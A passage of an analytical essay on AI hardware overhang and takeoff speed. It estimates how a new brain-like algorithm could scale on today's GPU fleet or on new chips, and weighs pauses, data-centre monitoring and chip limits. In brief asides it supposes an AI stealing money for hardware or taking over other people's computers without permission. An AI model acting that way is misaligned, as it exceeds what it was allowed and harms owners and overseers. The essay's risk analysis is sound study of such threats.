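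One CS-4 could hold a copy with 100 GB of weights, Byrnes's upper limit for what the brain stores. A copy with 100 TB of weights would need about 2,300 wafers. These chips could make a big difference to a compact system that learns separately from other copies, but much less to one that needs a weight for every synapse.

They are also being installed on a larger scale than neuromorphic chips. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Cerebras has contracted 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027. That is under 5% of the power at the large AI sites Epoch tracks.

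### What wouldn't start from zero

A new chip usually takes two to four years from the start of design to volume production. Intel announced its Loihi 2 chip in September 2021 and delivered Hala Point, a system built from those chips, in 2024. Even then, Hala Point wasn't a commercial product, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024).

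Chip factories can make many designs with the same equipment, which makes the wait for new hardware much shorter than if the industry had to build new production lines too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs, also makes Cerebras's wafers. Zhejiang University put 64 of its Darwin chips on one wafer using an established packaging method, similar to the one that joins GPUs to their memory. Some designs don't need modern factories. Newsbeast's *Κινεζικό έξυπνο τσιπ χαρτογραφεί τον εγκέφαλο 478 φορές ταχύτερα* reports on a Chinese chip that computes inside its memory and has 40-nanometre features, a very old manufacturing standard. Its developers say it was 50 to 478 times faster than A100 systems at reconstructing the folded surface of a brain. This is only one narrow task, but it suggests that a well-matched chip can make up for old manufacturing technology.

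Once a design works, output can grow quickly from a small base. Zacks Equity Research's *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026) says Cerebras expects its manufacturing capacity to grow more than tenfold during 2026. The discoverer would still have to compete with GPU makers for factory time, and the factories' existing customers have contracts, as data centre tenants do.

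The factories that made memory for GPUs could also make it for a new kind of machine. The installed fleet of about 30 million H100-equivalents has roughly 2.4 million TB of fast memory, enough for 4,000 systems of 600 TB. However, a participant in the Thousand Brains discussion mentions memory shortages and rising prices. Processing-in-memory chips would also need new designs. Xavier thinks their current drawbacks come mostly from a lack of investment and aren't fundamental.

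Buildings and electricity may be the most valuable part of the head start. Cerebras already has chips to sell, but its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, says data-centre availability limits the whole industry (CNA, *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*, 2026). A company that already had a site could replace its GPUs with the new chips and keep the same power supply, cooling plant and outside network connections. Oracle plans to run Cerebras hardware in its own data centres, and Hala Point fits in a standard rack. Engineers might have to replace the racks, pipes and links between chips, especially for an algorithm that sends vast numbers of tiny messages. That is still much less work than building a new site and connecting it to the grid.

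*Field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, would allow an earlier start. A chip designer on the Thousand Brains forum sketches a rack of 512 FPGAs that would run 4,096 learning modules and cost perhaps $250,000. At that price, a human-sized system of 200,000 modules would cost about $12 million. Xavier doubts that FPGAs would solve the memory problem, because each one still has to read its modules from ordinary memory. Adding FPGAs increases bandwidth, but so does adding CPUs. FPGAs may be most useful for testing a circuit before anyone pays to manufacture it.

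### Two jumps

An algorithm that is poorly suited to GPUs may still run well enough on them to be useful while engineers design chips that suit it. Its capabilities would then jump once on existing hardware and again when those chips arrived.

Cerebras (2026) argues in its share prospectus that every important new kind of computing ends up with its own chips, as graphics did with GPUs and mobile phones did with ARM processors. The company has an interest in this argument because it sells such chips, but its own history shows that existing hardware can remain good enough for years. Its founders began in 2015 and delivered their first systems in 2020, when few customers wanted them because GPUs weren't yet limiting AI. Large orders came only after AI running on GPUs had become valuable.

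The size of each jump depends on how badly the algorithm runs at first. Suppose a lab with 870,000 H100s finds an algorithm with a thousandfold efficiency gain. The algorithm runs on those chips at 0.3% utilization, compared with 40% for language models. Three years later, a manufacturer begins selling a chip that has the same peak speed as an H100 but runs the algorithm at 30% utilization.

first jump: 1,000 × (0.3% / 40%) = 7.5

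second jump: 30% / 0.3% = 100

After the first jump, the lab's GPUs do the work of 6.5 million running the old algorithm. Each new chip then does the work of 100 GPUs, so 8,700 new chips match the lab's cluster, and 300,000 match a world fleet of 30 million H100s. A modest first year of production could therefore add more compute than all the GPUs already installed, so the second jump could happen before manufacturers had replaced the fleet.

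With the same new chip, other starting points divide the total gain of 750 differently:

| Utilization on GPUs at first | First jump | Second jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | none (a quarter of the old algorithm's output) | 3,000 |
| 0.04% | none (equal to the old algorithm) | 750 |
| 0.3% | 7.5 | 100 |
| 3% | 75 | 10 |
| 10% | 250 | 3 |

If programmers found a way to share weights between copies and raised GPU utilization from 0.3% to 3% during the three years, most of the gain would come before the new chip was ready. The remaining factor of 10 would still justify making the chip, but its advantage over the installed fleet would be smaller.

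The algorithm would also keep changing during those years, and a chip designed for the first version might not suit a later one. One of the Thousand Brains researchers expects the final learning modules to look fairly different from today's, though he hopes that a chip built around the same kind of memory lookup would need only modest changes. The discoverer could reduce the risk by choosing programmable cores like SpiNNaker2's over fixed circuits, though these would be somewhat slower.

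## What each case implies for overhang and abruptness

A *hardware overhang* is a stock of computing power that existing algorithms cannot turn into some capability but a new algorithm can. People worry about it mainly because of *abruptness*, how little time passes between the first clear signs of a new method's power and its full effect. If an efficient algorithm needed a new kind of chip, the world would have years of notice while manufacturers designed and built it. If the algorithm suited GPUs, the notice might shrink to months or weeks, because the hardware is already running.

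### Where the argument comes from

The argument predates today's GPU fleet. Shulman and Sandberg, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), examined a forecast by several prominent AI researchers that computers more powerful than the brain would become cheap within a few decades, that people would write the software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg explains that critics usually attacked the software step, since people can own a fast computer without knowing how to program it.

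Shulman and Sandberg argue that if hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving them little for extra copies. The supply of new hardware will then limit what happens next. If software is the obstacle, they argue, hardware will keep improving after it is good enough for human-level AI, and whoever writes the program can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger ones. A pessimist about software should therefore expect human-level AI to come late and suddenly. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a change that is both late and smooth.

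Others soon made similar arguments. Salamon (2011) wrote that if software was the bottleneck, then by the time it was ready there might be enough hardware to run AIs far faster than humans think. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Computing Overhang* cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, describe AIs copied across cheap hardware until they outnumber people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. GPUs probably couldn't run a brain-like system that fast, since even a compact one looks limited to tens or perhaps a few hundred times human speed.

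Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) places the idea in a wider theory. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom suggests that hardware may have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

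The opposite of an overhang is also possible. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a case where people write the software before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare for a while. A brain-like system that needed 15,000 H100s per copy, the highest of the storage estimates, would come close to this even today.

These early authors mostly had Moore's law in mind. They pictured ordinary computers getting steadily cheaper while AI researchers struggled. Companies instead bought the present fleet to run an AI method that already works, and they bought it much faster than Moore's law alone would suggest. The potential overhang is therefore larger, but nearly all the hardware already has a user who values it.

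### Spare power after training, and spare power after a discovery

People use the word "overhang" for two situations that work differently. One arises when an AI takes far more compute to train than to run. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an AGI that takes a lot of compute to build but little to run, and that could run on many slow machines once built. LLMs have this asymmetry, but a brain-like system that needed no more compute to learn than a person does would have very little of it.

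The other situation doesn't depend on training costs. LessWrong defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Byrnes's scenario fits this definition because the chips already exist and only the algorithm is missing.

LessWrong gives an example from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. Someone running the 2003 algorithm on a 1988 computer would have had an enormous advantage. But the algorithmic gain built up over 15 years, averaging a little over a doubling each year. A large overhang can therefore exist without causing an abrupt change if people discover the better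 algorithms gradually.

### The case for an abrupt change

The argument for an abrupt change needs five premises:

1. The world has enough chips to run a great many copies of the new system.
2. The algorithm runs well on those chips.
3. Somebody who has the algorithm can obtain a large number of them quickly.
4. Nobody has already put weaker versions of the algorithm to wide use.
5. A large increase in copies, speed or size soon produces a large increase in what the AI can achieve.

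If all five hold, a method that most people had ignored could become extremely powerful within months.

There are probably enough chips. The roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in operation in autumn 2026 could run 30 million copies if each copy needed one. Even if each needed 1,250, they could run 24,000 copies, more than twice the number of staff at the leading AI labs.

Whether the algorithm runs well on GPUs is much less certain, because utilization could be anywhere from a few thousandths of a percent to over 20%. Discovering it quickly on a small cluster would be evidence that it runs tolerably well.

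A compute overhang would take time to use. Bostrom calls a rise from human-level AI to superintelligence fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A large lab would probably need one to three months to put several hundred thousand H100-equivalents on a new algorithm, so a takeoff that depended on them would fall in his moderate range. A fast takeoff would have to run on the few thousand chips that someone could gather in the first days, or on other people's computers that the AI took over without permission.

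The premise about increasing returns is more difficult than it looks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI systems could do AI research by themselves, developers could soon run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. These systems could then find software improvements that work on existing hardware, so progress wouldn't have to wait for factories.

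Sandberg's reasons for expecting an overhang partly undermine this. He thought software was the bottleneck because some steps in AI research must be done in sequence. A billionfold increase in hardware since 1970, and twenty times as many people in computer science, had not made machines anywhere near that much more intelligent. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. If that is right, 67,000 copies working at human speed won't do ten years of research in one year either. If adding researchers does little to speed up research, hardware is more likely to run ahead of software, but a sudden increase in the number of AI copies doing research will also achieve less with that hardware.

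Copies that think faster than people avoid part of this problem, and copies that do separate jobs for customers instead of research avoid more of it.

### Would people use weaker versions first?

People disagree most about the premise that nobody has already put weaker versions of the new algorithm to wide use. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, people will already be using a slightly worse one. In that case, the economy and the AI labs would change gradually, and the chips would move to the new method as it improved.

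A comment under *Superintelligence 6* applies this to hardware. If a human-level AI used very little hardware, its makers could cheaply buy much more. But hardware can replace good software to some extent, so it would be surprising if they weren't already using a lot of it. The comment treats Bostrom's point about reading the same way, since an AI that could read the whole internet quickly would probably have done so while still below human level. On this view, developers use up every easy source of improvement on the way to human level, and none is left for a sudden jump afterwards.

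Another reader replies that the right algorithm might be so unlike the usual approach that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, in which case nobody would have given it much hardware beforehand. But the same reader notes that the abruptness would then come from the algorithm, and the spare chips would only make its effects larger. Anyone who predicts an abrupt change still has to explain why the algorithm wouldn't improve in small steps.

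The reader's objection is correct. An overhang can multiply the effect of a sudden discovery, but it doesn't determine whether the discovery is sudden. That depends on how the new method's ability rises as people fix its faults, so the relevant evidence is about that rise.

Byrnes expects a very steep rise. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a "sharp localized takeoff", in which the new kind of AI emerges suddenly into an unprepared world. He concedes that technologies with very large potential profits seldom appear in a single leap years after they first became possible. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Wheeled suitcases show that people can miss an obvious idea for a long time, but they are weak evidence about a field where thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for new ideas.

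He also gives a reason why weaker versions might not attract much use. LLMs became useful early because they imitate text written by knowledgeable people. A system that had to learn everything from its own experience might look unimpressive until it was fairly close to human ability. A learner at the level of a six-year-old would be a major scientific advance but would have few customers, especially if LLMs could already do most of what customers wanted.

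Byrnes asks people who expect gradual progress what bottleneck would slow the rise. If the remaining steps take little computing power, little money and few people, he sees no reason why they should take many years. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on his critics, but they can meet it. They can point to training runs, since each round of improvement has to wait for the previous one to finish. Diagnosing what went wrong in each round would add more time, as would any learning that has to take place in the physical world.

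Such bottlenecks seem likely to stretch the rise over several months to perhaps two years. That would still be abrupt for a government, or for a company that plans its data centres three years ahead, but it would give rivals time to notice.

The best-known model of a gradual rise also predicts fast change. Tom Davidson's model, reviewed in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, ties AI progress to computing power. Davidson predicts about three years between AIs that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AIs within a year after that. Byrnes and Davidson disagree about whether the change takes months or years.

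### How many chips would the discovery itself use?

Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case suggests another objection. If finding the algorithm takes large experiments, the chips are already in use when it starts to work, and the discoverer has few more to add. The multiple that remains is easy to calculate:

room to expand = chips obtainable after the discovery / chips used to make it

Suppose the discoverer can get 870,000 H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI probably had for research at the end of 2025:

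| H100-equivalents used for the discovery | Room to expand |
|---|---|
| 165 | about 5,300 times |
| 16,500 | 53 times |
| 100,000 | 9 times |
| 435,000 | 2 times |

The same fleet can therefore create a huge overhang or almost none. A lab that used half its research chips to find the algorithm could then only double the number it was using, and it would already have had to justify that use to its managers. People inside the company would have known for months that something important was happening.

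A weakness of the small-discovery case is that a group with 165 chips would still have to get access to 870,000, by renting them, finding a backer, selling the idea or publishing it. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* suggests that a human-level AI might itself earn the money for more hardware, or steal it, and adds that this mostly applies to a few people in a basement, since a government project would already have the money. Byrnes's scenario involves just such a small group, so the suggestion matters more to his argument than it did to Bostrom's.

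Byrnes's "sharp localized takeoff" could well be sharp, because so many chips are ready. Keeping it local, meaning in the hands of one group, is harder because other people own the chips. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar criticism of Bostrom's book, doubting that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. Publishing the algorithm is probably the fastest way to get it running on millions of chips, but then every large lab gets it at about the same time. A lab that discovers the algorithm itself and keeps it secret has the best chance of a change that is both sharp and local, though even the largest lab used only about a tenth of the fleet at the end of 2025.

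Rival methods would also keep improving. Suppose the new algorithm starts with a thousandfold advantage, and LLM developers cut the operations they need to a third each year. After two years, if the new algorithm does not improve, its advantage is 1,000 / 9, or about 111. If it reaches 10% utilization and LLMs reach 40%, its gain on the same chips falls from 250 to 28. A discovery in a neglected field can lose much of its lead this way before anybody scales it up. This objection does not apply if Byrnes is right that LLMs will never do the same job, because a more efficient LLM would then be no substitute.

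### Cannell's case against a rapid takeoff

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell, whose memory estimates disagree with Byrnes's, argues against a much faster scenario, the "foom" popularized by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Cannell takes "foom" to mean a rise from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilization within days or hours.

Comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quote two of Cannell's premises. One is that brains are already reasonably *Pareto-efficient*, meaning a designer could hardly improve one quality, such as speed or energy use, without worsening another. The other is that intelligence requires computing power in predictable amounts, so progress is mostly smooth. If both are true, no undiscovered trick will let an AI think vastly better than a brain with the same resources, and a more capable AI will need more hardware.

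A reader objects that the same argument could be made about animals, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees without any great advance in the efficiency of brain tissue. If chimpanzee brains are also close to efficient, efficiency doesn't rule out a large change in what a species can do. If they aren't, it is unclear why human brains would be.

Cannell's argument is strong against a single AI that rewrites itself over a weekend but much weaker against a hardware overhang, because his premises limit how good each copy of an AI can be, and the overhang depends mostly on how many copies can run. An algorithm that only equals the brain could still be far more efficient than an LLM. Cannell estimates that each copy would need about one GPU when copies share weights, so a lab with 870,000 suitable GPUs could run hundreds of thousands of copies, none of them smarter than a person.

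Another reader's middle position fits the rest of the evidence better than either extreme. This reader expects software alone to yield an improvement of 10 to 1,000 times before the need for slow, expensive hardware changes blocks further progress. The reader worries about a hundredfold improvement, give or take a factor of ten, over 6 to 12 months, whereas stories of foom often involve an improvement of 10,000 times or more in the first few days.

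### What chess can show

Chess is one of the few fields in which somebody has measured an overhang. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors, 480 chess-only chips and what would now count as simple algorithms. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program.

The experiment used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess engines, and limited how many positions it could examine in each game to imitate a slower computer. It then simulated 10,000 matches against slowed versions of the same program and against older engines. The results gave each version an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Finally, the experiment used old benchmarks to convert the number of positions into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and then into the year when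 a typical computer reached that speed. The conversion could be wrong by 20% or more in computing power and by up to two years in time, which is small compared with the effect.

Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 MIPS, and an Intel 486 processor from 1994 ran at 70 MIPS. With this program, a desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue. The largest gap between old and new software was equivalent to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power, or a little over ten years of hardware progress.

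The gap shrank on the slowest machines because no program could do much on a 1980s computer. Stockfish gained about 150 more points between versions 8 and 11, but the study predicts diminishing returns on old machines, and its guess is that the total gap will stay below a factor of 1,000. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, did worse on old hardware. It needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, and some old machines couldn't run the larger networks.

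One weakness of the method is that the test kept memory constant, which is unrealistic for very old computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* also warns that new kinds of chips can make the comparison invalid. If AGI relies on hardware with a special feature, such as GPUs with a great deal of memory, older chips won't add to the overhang, however many there are. This is a real possibility for a brain-like system with 100 TB of weights.

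The measured gain from a new algorithm also depends on which hardware is used for the test. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two experiments. The first measures how little of the old hardware the new engine needs to beat the old engine. The second measures how much more of the new hardware the old engine needs to catch up. In an invented example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware, a gain of 100 times, while the old engine needs 10,000 times as much of the new hardware. The results differ because programmers design each engine for the computers of its time. A new algorithm run on GPUs that are already installed resembles the new engine on the old hardware, so the smaller number is the better guide.

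Chess supports the claim that better software can be worth a factor of hundreds on hardware that people already own, but not the claim that such a gain comes suddenly. Programmers improved chess engines over about twenty years, with new champions every few years. Stockfish's developers also tested their changes by playing enormous numbers of games on modern computers, so a programmer in 1994 could not easily have developed the same program, even though the machines of that time were good enough to run it.

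The study also shows roughly how much extra computing power helps. Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 on a 2019 computer with 100,000 MIPS, nearly 1,500 times the speed at which it matched Kasparov. By the Elo formula, that increase raises its expected score against a Kasparov-level player from 50% to 96%. This advantage is decisive in a game with one winner, but most work isn't like that. For example, a scientist whose ideas were right slightly more often would not be as useful as 1,500 scientists.

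### What two years of delay change

If the stock of chips grows by a factor of g each year, an algorithm discovered t years later can run on gᵗ times as many chips. If the stock grows as fast as sales have on average since 2022, by a factor of 3.3 a year, a two-year delay multiplies the number of chips by 3.3², or about 11. At the slower rate since 2024, a factor of 2.5 a year, the same delay multiplies it by about 6.

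| Delay | Stock grows 1.4 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 years | 5 | 98 | 390 |

The column for 1.4 corresponds to a doubling every two years, which is probably close to what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. The five-year figures at the two higher rates shouldn't be taken as forecasts. A fleet 98 times as large as today's would need about 3 terawatts at current efficiency, close to the world's average electricity use. Growth would have to slow, or chips would have to become far more efficient, well before the fleet reached that size.

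A larger stock of chips lets proportionally more copies run, but it doesn't shorten learning that must happen in sequence or the time managers take to check a surprising claim. The extra chips matter most after someone has a finished system and wants to run it widely.

### Does getting there sooner reduce the overhang?

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that AGI would be more likely to arrive gradually if it came soon, because there would be less of a compute overhang. This follows Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning that less hardware would be available for an early breakthrough than for a late one.

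Byrnes answers that the overhang already exists. If one gaming GPU can run a human-level system, the world has had more than enough hardware for years, and building AGI sooner can no longer prevent an overhang. It could still keep the overhang smaller than it would otherwise become.

Altman's argument works best if LLMs themselves become AGI. Their developers use as many chips as they can get, so each improvement runs on hardware that is already in use. The argument works badly if AGI comes from another algorithm, because the effort to reach AGI with LLMs pays for chips that the other algorithm could then use. Faster LLM development leads to an earlier discovery of a brain-like algorithm only if it helps the search, for example by providing AI research assistants. Otherwise it just makes the fleet larger.

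In 2010, Sandberg suggested several ways to respond if a late breakthrough would be dangerously sudden. People could try to remove the software obstacles early, speed up *brain emulation* (copying a particular brain in a computer), build institutions to limit an arms race, or deliberately slow Moore's law. He saw little hope for most of these. If removing the software obstacles were easy, researchers would already have done it. Emulation could get stuck on neuroscience and produce an overhang of its own, and few people would pay for protection against an event that seemed unlikely. He also doubted that anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

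### What a training pause does

Slowing AI down could mean not training larger models or not adding chips, and these have opposite effects on an overhang. If labs stop training but chipmakers keep building, the stock of chips grows while the algorithms stay the same. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog notes that many technologies wouldn't develop an overhang during a pause, because their bottleneck is research on the technology itself. For AI the bottleneck might be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI.

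A pause would make the change more abrupt, but the harm is limited because it wouldn't bring forward the date at which any given number of copies becomes possible. Suppose a brain-like algorithm would appear in 2027 without a pause and in 2029 with one, and chipmakers build on the same schedule in both cases. The world has the same number of chips in 2029 either way, but with the pause it goes from no copies to a large number within months, and people lose the two years in which they could have learned from a smaller number. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on what people do with the two extra years before the algorithm appears. Safety research that needs a working system to study would lose time, while research and institutions that don't need one would gain it.

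A pause would probably also reduce demand for chips. Labs use a large part of their computing power for research and training, and investors would pay less for data centres if the next model weren't coming. Some demand would remain because labs would still serve existing models to customers. If the stock of chips grew 1.5 times a year instead of 2.5, it would be about 2 times as large after two years instead of 6.

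The greater difficulty is that a pause on large training runs might not delay this discovery at all. Byrnes's training run takes 2 × 10²² operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is 500 times as many. A pause with a similar threshold would stop the large labs' main projects but allow a small group with an unusual algorithm to continue. It might even push some researchers toward methods that need little computing power, since they could work only on those.

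### When monitoring helps, and when chip limits do

Monitoring large data centres would help most if discovering the algorithm requires tens of thousands of chips. A training run of that size takes weeks and involves many people, so an inspector with access to the lab's records would have a fair chance of noticing it. Satellite images and electricity bills are much less useful, because they can show a site's size but not which program it runs.

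This kind of monitoring would miss a discovery made on 165 chips, but it might catch the expansion afterwards. A small group that wants 100,000 chips has to rent them from one of a few companies, and those companies could report any customer whose use grew a hundredfold within a few months. A lab that already controls its chips doesn't need a new contract, so outsiders would need a source inside the company or a rule requiring the lab to report large changes in what it uses its fleet for. In both cases the warning would come only weeks or months before the full effect, so it would be useful only to a government that had already decided how to respond.

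Limits on new chips would take longer to have an effect, because they wouldn't remove the 30 million H100-equivalents already running, which owners could keep in service for years. If a compact brain-like algorithm appeared tomorrow, a limit passed today would make almost no difference. But if the discovery is several years away, a limit could prevent a 6- or 11-fold increase in the number of copies the fleet could run. It would matter most if each copy needs hundreds or thousands of chips, because the fleet would then hold only tens of thousands of copies and adding more would make a bigger difference.

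Chip limits would be most effective if the algorithm needs new hardware. There would be no installed fleet to take over, only a few factories could make the chips, and a government would have years to act. But a limit based on arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) could miss machines like Intel's Hala Point, whose advantage comes from memory bandwidth. The limit would also have to count memory and bandwidth, and regulators would need to update it as designs changed.

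The three cases differ in how much warning there would be and who would benefit first. The table assumes a thousandfold efficiency gain, LLMs running at 40% utilization, and new chips that match an H100's peak speed and run the algorithm at 30% utilization.

| | Good fit (10% utilization on GPUs) | Poor fit (0.3%) | New hardware needed (below 0.04%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of jump | 250 times on the same chips | 7.5 times at first, then another 100 times on each new chip | None on GPUs; each new chip does the work of 750 GPUs running the old algorithm |
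| Delay | One to three months at a large lab; two to six months for an outsider to get 100,000 chips | Similar for the first jump, plus any time spent reworking the mathematics; two to four years for the second | Two to four years, less if a suitable chip is already on sale |
| Warning signs | A paper, a striking demonstration or a sudden large rental; perhaps nothing visible outside a secretive lab | Useful but expensive systems on GPUs, then orders for special chips | Working prototypes, recruitment of chip designers and reservations at factories |
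| Who benefits first | Labs and companies that already control large GPU fleets | The same labs at first, then whoever gets the new chips | Chip designers, their factories, and owners of sites with power to spare |
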